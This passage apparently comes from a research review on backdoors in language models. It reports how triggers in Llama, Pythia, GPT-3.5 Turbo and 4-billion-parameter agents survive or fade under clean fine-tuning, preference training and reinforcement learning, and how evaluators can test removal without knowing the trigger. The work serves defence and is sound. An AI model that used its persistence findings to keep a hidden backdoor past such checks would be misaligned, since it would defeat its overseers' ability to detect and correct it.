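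Souly and colleagues found both forgetting and persistence in their experiments. When they put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the clean examples that followed eventually removed the backdoor. After 100,000 clean examples, attack success was close to zero regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

In Pythia, the backdoor that switches from English to German faded much more slowly. During almost 1,000 further steps of clean pre-training, attack success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, which means it would drop about as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. The learning rate was the lowest of Pythia's training run, which may partly explain the slow decline, given what Sha and colleagues found about high rates. But the two experiments also differed in model, data and hidden behaviour.

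Early results don't reliably predict later ones. Souly and colleagues compared three Pythia backdoors, all with attack success near 100% at the start. One backdoor's attack success fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps.

Training against the hidden behaviour itself removed backdoors much more quickly. After training on about 100 German questions answered in English, attack success in GPT-3.5 Turbo fell below 30%. This isn't comparable with clean training on ordinary data, because choosing those examples required knowing that the hidden behaviour was answering in German.

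Hu and colleagues followed a backdoor from pre-training through three stages of clean training. For their 4-billion-parameter agents and the file-path trigger, attack success stayed steady. The share of prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on preferences between pairs of answers, and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on terminal tasks. The success rates per attempt were 48.7%, 48.3% and 50.9%.

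Supervised fine-tuning was the hardest of the three stages for the backdoor to survive. It ran for about 11,000 steps at a peak learning rate of 0.00004, while the preference training took only about 220 steps at a rate of 0.000001 and the reinforcement learning used 200 tasks. The Llama backdoor disappeared within about 3,100 steps at a rate similar to that of the supervised fine-tuning, so the amount of clean training can't by itself explain the different outcomes.

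It is unknown how much of the backdoor the supervised stage destroyed, because measured attack success was only 30.2% before that stage and rose during it, as the model learned the chat format used in the test. A tester who measured attack success only before the clean training would have badly underestimated it.

This was also the most persistent combination Hu and colleagues tried. With the rare string of symbols as the trigger, the rates were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. The small final drop to 10.5% means little, since individual runs ended between 3.8% and 20.0%.

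### When nobody knows the trigger

An evaluator who doesn't know the trigger can measure only the model's accuracy on clean inputs. That can show that the clean training did little harm to accuracy, but not that it removed a backdoor.

A defender who relies on clean accuracy alone can even choose the wrong treatment. In the results for the blended pattern, that defender would choose λ = 40, which lost the least accuracy but left by far the most of the backdoor. Measuring how far the weights have moved can't replace measuring attack success either, because no known distance guarantees removal.

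The evaluator can learn more by testing the treatment on published backdoored models whose triggers are known, preferably ones built on the same base model as the suspect, and measuring how often it removes the backdoor. Suppose the suspect has a 10% chance of having a backdoor, and any backdoor it has is equally likely to resemble each of the seven that Wei and colleagues tested. Ordinary fine-tuning left three of those seven largely intact, so the chance that the treated model has a strong backdoor is about 0.10 × 3/7, or 4.3%.

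After the distance method, none of the seven cases had attack success above 1.4%. But with only seven cases, the method's true failure rate could be as high as 35%, which would leave up to a 3.5% chance that a backdoor remains. Both estimates are far below the 9.8% chance that remained after the model passed a test of clean accuracy alone, but they depend on the suspect model's backdoor resembling those tested. They also come from image classifiers, so they are weak evidence about a language model.

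Rachapudi and colleagues propose a check that doesn't require the trigger. The tester starts training the suspect model and a clean model on an artificial trigger, and compares their losses at the start of that training. In their test, a backdoored Llama model had a clearly lower loss than a clean one. But the backdoored model had already learned up to nine artificial triggers from the same collection, so familiarity with that kind of example might explain the result. The check could also flag a successfully treated model, since the networks that Sha and colleagues treated relearned their trigger unusually fast.

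Evaluators should search for a trigger before the clean training. If Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner finds a candidate trigger in the untreated model, the evaluator can measure its attack success before and after the training. Searching afterwards may be harder, because clean training can make a trigger more specific without disabling it, as it did in Souly and colleagues' Pythia models.

The evaluator should keep a copy of the model from before the clean training. If the training did remove a backdoor, the old and new models will give very different answers to a request that contains the trigger. Running both on real requests and reading the largest disagreements might expose the backdoor, although most disagreements will have ordinary causes and the requests may never contain the trigger.
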